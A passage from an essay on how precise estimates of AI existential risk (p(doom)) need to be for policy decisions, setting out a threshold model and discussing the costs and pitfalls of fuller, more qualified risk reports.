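A minister whose p(doom) is 10% and one whose p(doom) is 50% should both support the measure, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. A minister whose p(doom) is 0.1% should oppose it. This fits Shapira's view that finding out whether someone's p(doom) is tiny matters more than finding out whether it is 30% or 70%.

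The threshold depends on the measure. It equals the share of what is at stake that the measure would sacrifice, divided by the fraction of the risk that it would remove. Suppose a long halt to AI development would halve the risk but sacrifice 10% of what is at stake. The halt would be worthwhile only if p(doom) were above 20%. The ministers at 10% and 50% would now disagree, while those at 0.1% and 10% would both vote against it.

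A range can therefore be precise enough for one decision and too wide for another. The researcher thinks that a month's study might move her estimate to 10% or 35%. Both figures are well above 1%, the threshold for the cheap measure, so she can support it without further study. But the threshold for the halt is 20%, her current estimate, so a month's study could easily change her vote. One AI risk modeller recommends working out such thresholds before estimating p(doom). A government can stop estimating if every plausible estimate is between 10% and 90% and it would do the same thing at any probability in that range.

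*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* makes a similar point about the coronavirus. Journalists who thought there was only a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic could have put that in a headline instead of reporting that panic was spreading. Either a 10% or a 50% chance was enough reason for their readers to buy some extra food.

This model leaves out a great deal. In it, the measure removes a tenth of the risk however large the risk is, but people who think catastrophe is almost certain usually think so because they expect such measures to fail. If the measure instead cut the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, someone who put the probability at 99% would expect it to fall only to about 98.9%, which would barely justify the measure.

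The model also leaves out what else the government could do with the money, whether the measure would increase other dangers, and who pays for it. A measure can pass the test even if most of its cost falls on people who never agreed to bear it. And the model treats every catastrophe as a total loss, although some people would consider a gentle AI takeover much less bad than extinction.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what is at stake. If it includes everyone who might live over the next million years, then even a very expensive measure costs a tiny share of it, and the threshold falls almost to zero. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, sets out an argument of this kind, in which a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation, even if we are 99% confident in a model on which they are low. Anyone who accepts this argument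 has little use for a precise p(doom) unless it is minuscule. But if the threshold is one in a million, they would have to tell one in a million from one in a billion, and nobody has shown that forecasters can do this for AI.

### What would it cost?

A fuller answer takes more effort to give and to follow. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, made a chart for people to mark their views on many separate questions. According to the post about Yudkowsky's thread, the chart is too complex for anything except an occasional survey. A person who has to prepare nine items before answering may decide not to answer. The one-sentence version is more realistic for conversation, and the longer one suits an article or an interview.

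Some people may not want to reveal whom they defer to. A speaker who admits to deferring may look less impressive than one who confidently states someone else's number, so people have little reason to be the first to admit it. A commenter on Clarke's post had spent a year asking people how they reached their timelines. Some had just heard a lot of people give the same date, and others didn't reply. The commenter also doubted that one survey would help much unless other people helped establish better habits.

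A more detailed answer can also add false precision. The researcher began with one guess, and her longer answer contains six, so a listener may think she calculated them carefully. But if she isn't sure whether her p(doom) is 10% or 35%, she can hardly be sure that extinction makes up exactly a quarter of it. She could reduce this risk by saying "mostly loss of control, not extinction" instead of 5% and 15%, and by leaving out any number she would have to invent on the spot.

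Even a careful answer may lose its qualifications when other people repeat it. Christiano specified his events and assumptions and warned readers not to defer to any of his figures, but other people still reduced his post to "46%" or "50%". A one-sentence answer may be more likely to keep its qualifications, because a journalist can quote all of it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reports like these make anyone's estimates more accurate. The research on rounding shows only that making forecasts coarser reduces their accuracy. An experimenter could collect ten p(doom)s, including some from speakers who defer to others in the set, then show one group of readers the bare numbers and another group the same estimates in the one-sentence form. Both groups would then say what event each speaker meant and how many independent opinions they had read. To test accuracy as well,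 the experimenter could repeat this with forecasts about AI that will resolve within a year, and ask each group to combine them into one probability.
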